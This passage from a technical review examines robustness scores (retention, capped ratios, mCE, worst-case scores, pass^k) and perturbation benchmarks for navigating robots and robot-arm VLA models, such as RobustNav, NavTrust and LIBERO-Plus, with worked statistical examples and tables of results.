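Here m_0 is the agent's clean performance and m_k is its performance under fault k. The score has two versions, one based on success rates and the other on success weighted by path length. In the second, a successful episode counts as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the robot travelled. If a robot reaches the kitchen by a route twice as long as necessary, the episode counts as 1 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, so only the second is sensitive to faults that cause detours but not failures.

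LIBERO-MOR uses a similar score, RR, which divides the success rate over all perturbed episodes by the clean success rate. For one agent on one set of tasks, with equally many episodes per fault, PRS and RR are equal because every ratio has the same denominator. They can differ when averaged over task sets with different clean rates. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 45% on easy tasks and stays at 10% on an equal number of hard ones. The mean of the two ratios is 0.75, but the pooled ratio is 0.55 because most of the agent's clean successes were on the easy tasks, where its success rate halved.

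### When the scores disagree

| | Clean success | Success under the fault | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 63% | 27 points | 0.70 |
| Agent B | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 0.90 |

Agent B is more robust by both drop and retention, but A succeeds more often with and without the fault. If the fault occurs in a share w of episodes, A's overall lead is 40 − 22w points, which is still 18 points when the fault is always present. A is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the task completed, however often this fault occurs. B's high retention matters more to a developer, who might find something in B's design worth copying into A.

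The drop can make weak agents look more robust than they are, because an agent can't lose more points than it starts with. B, for example, could not have lost more than 50. Retention corrects for this by measuring the share of clean success an agent keeps, so the two measures can rank agents differently. In LIBERO-MOR, the model UniVLA loses fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT (39 against 44) but retains a smaller share of its clean success (50% against 53%), because it starts from 79% instead of 92.5%.

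Retention is also insensitive to small losses by very good agents. An agent whose success rate falls from 99% to 98% retains about 99% of its success but fails twice as often.

Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both success rates alongside RR. This is the right minimum, because a reader can calculate the drop and the retention from the two rates but cannot recover the rates from the retention alone. A retention of 0.90 could mean a fall from 50% to 45% or from 100% to 90%.

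Retention means little when an agent's clean success rate is near zero. If a fault is harmless and an evaluator runs 200 separate episodes in each condition, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error on retention of about ±0.07 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, the margin is about ±1.4, which is wider than the range from 0 to 1. That agent would average four clean successes in 200 episodes, so two more or fewer under the fault would change its retention by 0.5. Its few successes may also be lucky, such as episodes that start next to the goal, which a fault would hardly affect. If the clean success rate is zero, retention is undefined.

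### Ratios above 1 and ratios capped at 1

Jiang and colleagues give the range of PRS as 0 to 1, but the formula doesn't cap ratios at 1, and some of their results exceed it. A navigation agent called L3MVN succeeded in 50% of clean episodes and in 51% when they coarsely rounded its depth readings, a retention of 1.02. Chance could easily explain a difference this small. Some perturbations may also help the agent. For example, capital letters might make the landmarks in an instruction easier for a model to pick out.

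A fault can change many outcomes and still leave retention at exactly 1. If 20 of 200 matched episodes change from success to failure and another 20 change from failure to success, retention is 1 although a fifth of the outcomes changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with this by counting the tasks that improve separately from those that get worse, then applying a paired statistical test. Some outcomes will change even between two clean runs, so the number of changes under a fault needs to be compared with that background rate.

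Rabanser and colleagues avoid ratios above 1 by capping them. For tool faults, their score is

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

where Acc_0 is accuracy in clean conditions and Acc_fault is accuracy with the faults injected. They calculate R_env in the same way for changes to data formats and tool interfaces, and R_prompt for reworded requests. The overall robustness score is the average of the three:

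R_Rob = (R_fault + R_env + R_prompt) / 3

The cap keeps every score between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to average robustness with consistency and predictability. But it also biases the average downward, because it lowers ratios that land above 1 by chance without raising those that land below. If a harmless fault gives a measured ratio of 1.1 in one test and 0.9 in the next, the ratios average 1.0, but the capped scores of 1.0 and 0.9 average 0.95.

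The table shows the expected capped score for a harmless perturbation. It uses the two benchmark sizes from Rabanser and colleagues: 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general-assistant tasks. It assumes five independent runs of each task in each condition, with the same chance of success on every task.

| True success rate in both conditions | Expected score, 26 tasks | Expected score, 165 tasks |
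|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Every entry should be 1. The shortfall grows as the success rate falls, although Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy. The shortfall also depends on consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks produces no sampling noise and scores exactly 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.96 on the smaller benchmark. The capped ratio therefore counts a little of the second agent's inconsistency as a lack of robustness.

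This bias hardly matters when a fault cuts an agent's success rate by a third, because the measured ratio then rarely reaches the cap. It matters more for scores near the maximum, and Rabanser and colleagues report that most of their models score close to it for tool faults and environment changes. Averaging the three scores doesn't remove the bias, because the cap shifts all three in the same direction. Publishing the uncapped ratio with its margin of error would avoid the problem.

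### Errors relative to a reference model

ImageNet-C compares a classifier with AlexNet instead of with its own clean score. For corruption type c, with E_{s,c} as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

A score of 80, in percent, means that the classifier makes four errors for every five that AlexNet makes on the same damaged images. The mean over the 15 corruption types is the mCE. A second version counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

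Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet))

The two versions rank ResNet-50 and AlexNet in opposite orders, just as success and retention do for agents A and B. ResNet-50's mCE of 77 is much better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative score of 105 is slightly worse than AlexNet's.

Dividing a classifier's error rate on each corruption by a reference model's stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes each corruption's weight depend on the reference, so changing the reference can reverse a close ranking. Suppose the reference model misclassifies 50% of brightened images and 90% of noisy ones. Classifier X misclassifies 30% and 80%, and classifier Y misclassifies 40% and 68%. After division, X averages 0.74 and Y averages 0.78, so X is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference would do, even one that is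 always wrong. With that reference, the averages become 0.55 and 0.54, so Y is better.

Scores that compare an agent with its own clean performance avoid this dependence. Benchmark builders also don't have to run an ageing reference agent on every new fault.

### The worst case

The worst-case score is the lowest success rate over all tested conditions:

S_worst = min over c of S_c

A model's score under one type of perturbation can be very different from its average. OpenVLA-OFT's overall RR in LIBERO-MOR is 53%, but it retains only 0.4% of its clean success when the instruction contains extra, distracting clauses. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that wordy instructions could make the robot fail almost every time.

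The worst-case score is useful when nobody knows how often each fault will occur. Success in use is an average of the S_c, weighted by how often each condition occurs, so it cannot be lower than the smallest S_c, whatever the weights are. This holds only if the list covers every condition the agent will meet, including combinations of faults. It may not hold against an attacker, who could search for a new change that defeats this agent.

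Adding conditions can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, and one impossible condition makes the score useless. If a benchmark includes a completely black camera image, every camera-only robot will score close to zero. Sampling noise also lowers the score. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% in all 66 combinations of fault and severity, and an evaluator runs 200 independent episodes of each. The lowest measured rate will average about 73%. Rerunning the lowest-scoring condition with new random seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate.

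### Succeeding every time

A company whose agent handles thousands of refunds may need it to get the same request right every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, proposed a score for this called pass^k. It is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an evaluator runs each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimate is

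pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, it is 70 out of 210, or 0.33.

The older score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

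For the same ten runs and k = 4, pass@k is 1, because any four runs include at least two successes. Pass@k suits programming problems where automatic tests can pick out a working program, but not tasks like issuing refunds, where the customer can't choose the best of four attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

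Raising each task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and runs it twice. The true pass^2 is 25%, but the estimate is 0%, 25% or 100%, depending on the number of successes, and averages 37.5%. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), this method amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count one successful run several times. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that the corresponding method for pass@k gives results that are consistently too low.

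If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. An agent can also average 90% when its chance of success varies between tasks or its runs are not independent.

| How the 90% average arises | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | almost 100% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 58% | almost 100% |
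| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent; if runs are also independent, it equals the average success rate raised to the power k. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) attributes deviations from this power rule to dependence between runs. Dependence can cause deviations on a single task, but when tasks differ in difficulty, the average across them deviates from the rule even if all runs are independent.

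Differences in task difficulty can raise pass^k far above what the average success rate suggests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, but the published figure is 47%. That figure is somewhat inflated because it was calculated with the shortcut, which adds 0.36 for a task solved in 19 of 20 runs, while the unbiased estimate adds nothing. Most of the gap, though, must come from tasks that Astra solves nearly every time. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 18%. It could still be useful to someone who can easily check each result and try again.

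*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^q by the ordinary success rate, where q is the number of attempts. If the runs are independent, this ratio is the chance that the next q − 1 attempts at a task succeed, given that the first one did. The ratio has the same weakness as retention, since an agent that always solves the same 5% of tasks and no others gets a perfect 1.

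### The reliability surface and what averages hide

Pass^k measures repetition under fixed conditions. ReliabilityBench extends it to reworded requests and faulty tools:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k at rewording level ε and tool-fault level λ

R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary clean success rate. At ε = 0.1, the benchmark replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the user's conditions. At 0.2, it adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. A λ of 0.2 means about 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, for instance by timing out or returning incomplete data. Success depends only on the final state, such as whether the right meeting is in the calendar, so the wording of the request doesn't affect how the result is judged.

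The surface can reveal combinations of faults that tests of single faults miss. An agent may cope with reworded requests and with failing tools, but not with both at once. However, Gupta measured only a small part of the surface, with k = 2, three values of ε and two of λ. This gives six points for each combination of model and agent design, with each point based on two runs of 20 tasks. Two runs test consistency only weakly, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task still has a pass^2 of 81%.

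To summarise the surface, Gupta defines its volume:

V = ∫∫∫ R(k, ε, λ) dk dε dλ

with ε and λ both running from 0 to 1. The measurements stop at 0.2 for each, which covers 4% of that square, and the benchmark doesn't define any level above 0.3. The published volumes of 0.900 and 0.875 must therefore be averages over the measured points or extrapolations from them.

Even a fully measured volume would not show how an agent's success rate varies between conditions. Suppose agent C succeeds in 95% of clean episodes, 90% with reworded requests, 90% with tool faults and 45% with both. Agent D succeeds in 80% of episodes in all four conditions. Both average 80% across the conditions. If 90% of real episodes are clean, 4% have only reworded requests, 4% have only tool faults and 2% have both, C succeeds 94% of the time and D 80%. If 20% are clean, 10% have only reworded requests, 10% have only tool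 faults and 60% have both, C's rate falls to 64% and D's stays at 80%.

Pooling can also make the baseline harder to interpret. Gupta reports 96.88% success without rewording (ε = 0), which equals 155 of 160 runs. The experiment made 160 such runs only when both agent designs and both fault levels are counted together, so the baseline appears to include runs with tool faults. The reported loss from rewording is therefore an average over working and failing tools, and it doesn't show whether rewording does more harm when the tools are failing.

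When a score averages all perturbations equally, each group of perturbations counts in proportion to its size. In LIBERO-MOR, vision accounts for 45% of the overall score and the surroundings for 9% because the benchmark has more camera faults than faults in the surroundings. Giving each of the five injection points equal weight would make little difference here, raising the mean RR of the seven models from 58% to 60%, but it would matter more for a model with one severe weakness.

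Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes. The same objection applies to their robustness score, which averages results on three kinds of perturbation. An agent that scores 1, 1 and 0.4 gets 0.80, the same as an agent that scores 0.80 on all three.

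## Robots that navigate

Benchmarks for navigating robots mostly use two tasks. In instruction following, the robot receives a written or spoken route, such as "leave the bedroom, turn left and stop by the sofa". In object search, it receives only the name of an object, such as a chair, and must find one in a building it has not seen. In both tasks, the robot must decide when it has arrived, so it fails if it reaches the target but keeps driving.

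Researchers run most of these tests in simulators. *Habitat* (2019), one of the most widely used, places a virtual robot inside 3D scans of real buildings and renders what its camera would see. The robot's movements determine its next image, so entrants in the Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition, upload a program instead of a file of answers. The organisers run it in unfamiliar buildings. A typical agent can drive forward 25 cm, turn by 15 or 30 degrees, or stop, and has a few hundred steps to finish.

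### RobustNav and its successors

Chattopadhyay and colleagues built RobustNav on 15 simulated flats that their agents had not seen in training. They tested object search and an easier task, point navigation, in which the agent knows the goal's coordinates and its own position. For each task, they trained one agent with a colour camera and another with both colour and depth cameras. The agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error, in clean conditions, to turn images into movements.

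Seven perturbations damaged the colour image: dim light, motion blur, defocus blur, grainy noise, dirt on the lens, a cracked lens and a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees. Four more changed what the agent's commands did. One made every movement too long or too short by a fixed amount, another made that error vary from step to step, a third pulled the robot sideways as it drove, and the last disabled turns in one direction.

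The table gives success rates in percent for some of these perturbations, with blur, dirt and dim light at the highest of five severities.

| Perturbation | Point navigation, colour only | Point navigation, colour and depth | Object search, colour only | Object search, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Dim light | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Defocus blur | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
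| Narrow field of view | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Dirty lens | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| Sideways drift | 95.7 | 93.4 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Turns disabled in one direction | 20.6 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

When agents had a depth camera, a dirty lens on the colour camera barely affected point navigation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that agents with depth rely much less on the colour image. This makes sense because a point-navigation agent already has the goal's coordinates and can find obstacles in the depth readings. An agent looking for a television still has to recognise it, and with a dirty lens it lost 14 points even with depth. The depth readings always stayed clean, so these results apply to faults that spare the depth sensor, and a splash that covered both lenses could do more harm.

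A builder cannot rank faults for a robot by their effect on the classification of single images. Grainy noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, the network the agents used to process images, from 70% to 8%, while dirt reduced it to 20%. But in point navigation with a colour camera, agents succeeded 67% of the time under noise and only 34% under dirt.

Combining an image fault with a movement fault did little extra damage in point navigation. The colour-only agent kept 34% of its clean success rate with a dirty lens and 97% with drift. If the faults do not interact, multiplying these shares gives an expected success rate of 32.5% under both, and the measured rate was 32.9%.

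Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that under perturbation, the agents collided more often and did not get as close to the goal. In object search, they also stopped in the wrong place or failed to stop when the object was in range. To measure the effect of these stopping errors, the researchers ended each episode as soon as the object came into range. This raised success under combined blur and drift from under 5% to about 18%, so the agent had been reaching many objects without stopping correctly.

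Further training in the damaged test flats raised point-navigation success with a dirty lens from 34% to 92%. Some of this gain may come from learning those particular flats, but the dirty image evidently still contained most of what the agent needed. With the narrow field of view, success reached only 73% after the same training. *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents* (Rajic, 2022) tested two successful entries from the 2021 Habitat Challenge under image and movement faults. Both did worse overall, but one handled several faults easily because its developers had designed it to be robust.

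### The agents and perturbations in NavTrust

Jiang and colleagues test seven newer agents, most of which use large pretrained models. The agents differ in what they do with depth readings, and this difference matters a great deal.

| Agent | Task | How it decides where to go |
|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Instruction following | From colour video, without a map or depth |
| Uni-NaVid | Instruction following | From colour video, without a map or depth |
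| ETPNav | Instruction following | From a graph of places, which it builds using panoramic images and depth |
| VLFM | Object search | A vision-language model ranks unexplored areas on a grid map built from depth |
| L3MVN | Object search | A language model ranks unexplored areas on a grid map built from depth |
| WMNav | Object search | A vision-language model reasons over panoramic colour images, and depth gives positions |
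| PSL | Object search | From colour images alone |

NavTrust has 17 perturbations. Eight affect the colour image: motion blur, defocus blur, lens flare, splashes, a dark disc over the centre, dim light, dim light with sensor noise, and randomly blacked-out frames. Four affect depth: Gaussian noise (random errors in the readings), missing readings, false echoes, and coarse rounding. The other five affect the instruction and include the malicious prompts discussed earlier.

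Object search takes place in HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings. The routes come from two datasets, R2R and RxR, and RxR's instructions are longer and more detailed than R2R's. All episodes are in buildings that the agents did not see in training.

### Noisy depth and the map

Gaussian noise is the most destructive depth fault. The table gives success rates in percent, with ETPNav's results from RxR.

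| Agent | Clean | Gaussian noise | Missing readings | False echoes | Coarse rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | over 25 | 27 | 49 |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 25 | 34 | 51 |
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | about 44 | 47 | 51 |
| ETPNav | 56 | 53 | 37 | 53 | about 52 |

The two "about" figures follow from the average retention of 0.87 that Jiang and colleagues report for both WMNav and ETPNav.

VLFM and L3MVN turn depth readings into an occupancy grid, a floor plan divided into small squares marked free, blocked or unknown. They then choose goals at frontiers, where free squares border unknown ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to corrupted depth readings distorting this grid. That is plausible, but they did not test it by repairing the grid while leaving the depth readings noisy.

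In *ERA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of depth error by replacing the depth sensor with a neural network that estimates depth from colour images with an average error of about 10%. On a newer version of HM3D, VLFM's success rate fell from 68.2% to 10.8% and L3MVN's from 63.2% to 29.2%.

To find out why, they moved a virtual camera along the same paths in 120 episodes and built VLFM's map twice, once from sensor depth and once from estimated depth. With estimated depth, the map lost all its frontiers in 114 episodes, half of them during the robot's first look around. In 108 episodes, false obstacles enclosed the robot. Neither happened with sensor depth. Most false obstacles lay within 25 cm of real ones, so they thickened walls and furniture until doorways closed. VLFM then had nowhere left to explore and ended its search.

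Such errors accumulate because VLFM never removes an obstacle from its map. If each free square had a 1% chance of wrongly appearing blocked in each frame, 63% of free squares would be marked as blocked after 100 frames. L3MVN clears squares that its current view shows to be free, but 56% of the false obstacles in its map remained at the end of an episode.

Huang and colleagues then changed the map without improving the depth estimates. Letting later observations erase false obstacles raised VLFM's success rate from 10.8% to 50.7%. Also letting it move to other reachable places after it ran out of frontiers raised the rate to 61.7%, which is 90% of its success rate with the sensor. The same two changes raised L3MVN's rate from 29.2% to 59.1%. This is strong evidence that most of the loss comes from how these agents use depth. However, Huang and colleagues did not test the changes against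 Gaussian noise, which is random, whereas errors in estimated depth are similar from one viewpoint to the next.

Two other systems fit this explanation. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) describes an agent that fails under strong Gaussian depth noise, with a typical error of 20 cm at 2 m and 80 cm at 4 m. Its developers attribute the failure to the step that projects depth onto an overhead map. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) picks a point in the camera image and reads the depth only there. An average error of 16% in that reading lowered its success rate from 66.2% to 63.4%. The test was somewhat lenient, because it moved any impossible destination to the nearest valid one, but the depth error was larger than the one that sharply reduced VLFM's success.

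WMNav's resilience probably has a similar cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its decisions depend mainly on the colour panorama, so bad depth data rarely affects them. ETPNav's resilience is harder to explain, because it predicts its next possible destinations from depth alone and still loses only 3 points to Gaussian noise. Its graph of places may help because it has no grid squares for false obstacles to fill. Depth faults make ETPNav's routes less efficient, however. Both systems retain 0.87 of their success rate under these faults, but ETPNav retains 0.79 of its path-weighted score, against 0.86 for WMNav.

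Depth maps can also be wrong on physical robots. *EffiNav* (2026) reports that obstacles were missing or incomplete in the overhead map of a four-legged robot with a standard depth camera. Adding estimated depth did not help, because the estimates were inconsistent from one step to the next.

### Damaged images

Image faults rarely cause such a collapse in NavTrust. Defocus blur, flare and splashes lower success by 6 to 7 points on average. Black-outs lower it more for agents without depth (22 points for NaVid, 25 for Uni-NaVid and 27 for PSL) than for agents with depth (15 for ETPNav and none for L3MVN). Dim light with sensor noise is the worst image fault for agents that use only colour images, lowering success by about 29 points for NaVid on R2R and 31 for PSL. Agents that succeed despite a damaged image usually take longer routes.

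VLFM has the highest average retention under image faults, at 0.94, and loses at most a couple of points in dim light, but it fails completely under Gaussian depth noise. An agent chosen for its average robustness to image faults could therefore fail on a robot with a poor depth camera.

Jiang and colleagues credit VLFM's tolerance of damaged images to its separation of mapping from recognition and to the varied real-world images used to train its vision-language model. For WMNav and ETPNav, they point to panoramic views, which might let a robot find a usable landmark in one part of the scene when another part is unclear. But they compared complete agents that differ in many ways, and did not remove the panorama or swap the vision-language model to isolate either one's effect. WMNav and ETPNav also both use depth, which could explain some of their advantage. RobustNav's narrow-view test supports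 the panorama explanation only indirectly, because its agents had trained with a wider view.

In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two other instruction-following agents that use only colour images, StreamVLN and JanusVLN. Darkening the image by about 80% lowered success by roughly 4 points for both. Strong motion blur reduced StreamVLN's success from 57% to 35% and JanusVLN's from about 60% to 6%. When the camera swung 40 degrees left and right on alternate steps, success fell to around 20% for both. The researchers chose these settings as stress tests, and few robots would swing their cameras that far at every step.

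Together with NavTrust's results, the small loss from darkening suggests that sensor noise causes much of the performance drop in dim light, but this evidence is weak because the two tests used different agents. The effect of dim light also depends on the task. In RobustNav, it lowered the colour-only agent's score by 4 points in point navigation and by 20 in object search.

*Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) studied a simulated drone that normally follows lines and reads QR codes. In a degraded environment, its performance collapsed, and it either failed at junctions or had to rely on a vision-language model to interpret what it saw. Larger models coped better. But large pretrained models alone did not protect NaVid or Uni-NaVid in NavTrust, so model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

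### Reworded instructions

Changing the wording of route instructions can lower an agent's success rate as much as damaging the camera image. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for NavTrust's three instruction-following agents on RxR.

| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words in capitals | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Words masked, at the 50% setting | −12 | −21 | −28 |
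| Friendly or novice style | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Professional or formal style | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |

ETPNav succeeds in 56% of clean episodes but in less than 20% when instructions use professional or formal wording. Jiang and colleagues think the rare synonyms in these rewrites largely explain the drop. ETPNav's instruction encoder, which converts text into numbers, is small and was fine-tuned on a narrow range of instruction styles. An unfamiliar word may be split into fragments that the rest of the agent never learned to link to places or movements. NaVid and Uni-NaVid use larger language models trained on a wide range of web text.

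This explanation is also untested, since nobody repeated the experiment with a different encoder in ETPNav. Rewriting instructions in the style of the training data helped ETPNav most, which gives the explanation some support. But a language model wrote the stylistic variants, so part of the loss may come from variants that changed or dropped route details.

Results outside English suggest that the range of languages in the navigation training matters more than the size of the encoder. Uni-NaVid uses a large language model but learned to navigate mostly from English instructions. It succeeds in 55% to 59% of clean English episodes but only 11% to 12% of those in Hindi and Telugu. ETPNav, which was trained on instructions in all these languages, succeeds in 54% to 60% of episodes in each.

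Drones also have trouble with rewording. In *Fly as Instructed* (2026), a drone agent completes 80.6% of individual instructions, but only 38.2% of flights succeed under both of two equivalent wordings. This stricter score would be lower even if wording made no difference, because either attempt can fail. But if each wording succeeded 80.6% of the time, both would succeed in at least 61% of pairs. A rate of 38.2% means that the paired instructions succeeded at most 69% of the time on average. Rewording may have lowered their success rate, or the paired flights may have been harder.

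Even unaltered instructions can be unclear. Wang, Fang and colleagues took 100 successful and 100 failed StreamVLN episodes and asked three large AI models to judge whether each instruction left the route ambiguous. On average, the models found ambiguity in about 48% of the failures and 23% of the successes. This suggests that a "clean" benchmark already includes some of the vague instructions that a perturbation test is meant to add. However, the models' judgements may be wrong, and the result does not prove that ambiguity caused the failures.

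### Movement faults, severity and simulated images

NavTrust represents vibration and wheel slip only through their effects on the image, such as motion blur, because Jiang and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would work in any simulator. It does not perturb the robot's movements, so it cannot measure how well an agent recovers when a wheel slips.

RobustNav suggests that small movement errors matter little, but its agents travelled short distances and were not legged robots. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-following agents on simulated humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots with realistic physics. Performance dropped significantly, partly because of collisions and falls, which a simulator with idealised movement leaves out. Limited camera views and changes in lighting also contributed.

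The timing of an error also seems to matter. In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), agents chose randomly among their likely actions, instead of always taking the best one, at an average of 40% of steps. This lowered a standard agent's path-weighted score by 4.1 points, while disturbing only its first three steps lowered it by 22.2. Training the agent on more varied routes reduced these losses to 1.0 and 10.0 points.

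Some agents perform almost as well under perturbation. *ProtoVis-Nav* (2026) reports a drone agent that succeeds in 50.8% of clean episodes, 49.5% with image noise, 47.7% with inaccurate movements and 46.4% with errors in its estimated position. If these settings resemble the drone's working conditions, its clean score overstates its reliability by less than 5 percentage points. However, the agent's developers ran this test themselves, using the benchmark's "seen" split rather than unfamiliar surroundings.

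NavTrust uses only one severity per dataset, which makes such comparisons difficult. Under depth faults, ETPNav retains 87% of its clean success on RxR at a severity of 0.5, but only 62% on part of R2R at a severity of 0.6. The routes also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the slightly stronger faults.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred increasing shares of the past images that four agents keep in memory. With half of the images blurred, CorrectNav succeeded in 50% of episodes and AwareVLN in 49%. With 90% blurred, CorrectNav's success rate fell to 36% and AwareVLN's to 16%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 134 episodes, which would give each a margin of error of up to about 8 points, so the two agents are indistinguishable at 50% blurred but clearly different at 90%.

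NavTrust's main results also come from filters applied to simulated images. A small trial on a physical robot gives only a limited check on those results.

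## Robots that handle objects

Many perturbation tests for robot arms start from LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues published in 2023 to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. It simulates a Franka Panda, a common research arm, working at a table. Each of its four suites has ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm always puts a black bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task, such as on the stove or in a drawer. In LIBERO-Object, the arm puts a named item, such as the ketchup, into a basket. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal include opening a drawer and turning on the stove. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door.

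Developers usually fine-tune a VLA model on demonstrations of these same 40 tasks before testing it. The clean score therefore measures how well the model performs tasks it was trained on, with the same arm, camera and table.

The five leading models of the nine that Cui and colleagues tested scored between 96.6% and 97.6% in clean conditions, which leaves almost no room to improve on this test. That one-point range is too narrow to rank them, since even the clean score pooled across eight models has a 95% interval 3.5 points wide. The same five models average between 71% and 85% across the hardware faults in LIBERO-RIG.

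A score near 100% also doesn't show whether a model looks for the ketchup or just moves to where it has always been.

### Memorised positions and ignored instructions

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of memorisation by changing the objects' positions and appearance, the background and lighting, the instruction, and sometimes the goal itself. Changing the goal gives the robot a different task, so it isn't a perturbation. But it does test whether a model acts on its instruction at all, since a model that has memorised a movement will carry out the old task.

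Fei and colleagues ran a test of this kind in LIBERO-Plus. They asked for another item, such as the tomato sauce, in scenes where the usual task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm still tended to fetch the original object. Several models also coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved. This suggests that the models had learned where to reach in a familiar scene more than which object to reach for.

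The main LIBERO-Plus test applies seven kinds of perturbation to ten models. Results from two newer models show how much of the lost performance developers have since recovered. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ABot-M0 on the standard LIBERO tasks and tested it without further training for LIBERO-Plus. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested MCF-Proto, which represents movements differently. The table gives success rates in percent for these two models and four of the original ten.

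| Model | Clean | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
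| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 79.1 |
| MCF-Proto | 97.7 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 82.1 |

Changing the camera lowered success rates by an average of 62 points across the original ten models, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered them by 60, while a new background lowered them by only 23. The effect of the camera change depended heavily on whether the model also had a camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 59.7% of attempts when the scene camera moved, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

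ABot-M0 succeeded in 80% of the 10,030 perturbed variants in LIBERO-Plus, each of which Ma and colleagues ran once. If the seven kinds of perturbation count equally, OpenVLA-OFT averages 73%, ABot-M0 81% and MCF-Proto 82%. The gap between clean and perturbed scores has shrunk from about 24 points to about 16. The largest gain was on changed starting poses, but both newer models still score lowest on these and on camera changes.

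MCF-Proto's design offers one explanation for that gain. Many VLA models express movements in fixed coordinates, so reaching for a drawer handle from the left and from the right requires different numbers. At each step, MCF-Proto instead predicts a rotation R and builds a movement in its own rotated coordinates from a small set of reusable patterns. It then converts the result back:

Δx = R Δx_local

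If the arm starts in an unfamiliar place, the model can in principle reuse the same local movement and change only R. But the models it outperforms also differ from it in other ways, and ABot-M0, which instead takes geometric features from a separate network, improved almost as much.

### Faults in the robot's own hardware

Testing nine models on LIBERO-RIG's eleven hardware faults, each at five severities, took 881,500 episodes and about 54,000 GPU-hours.

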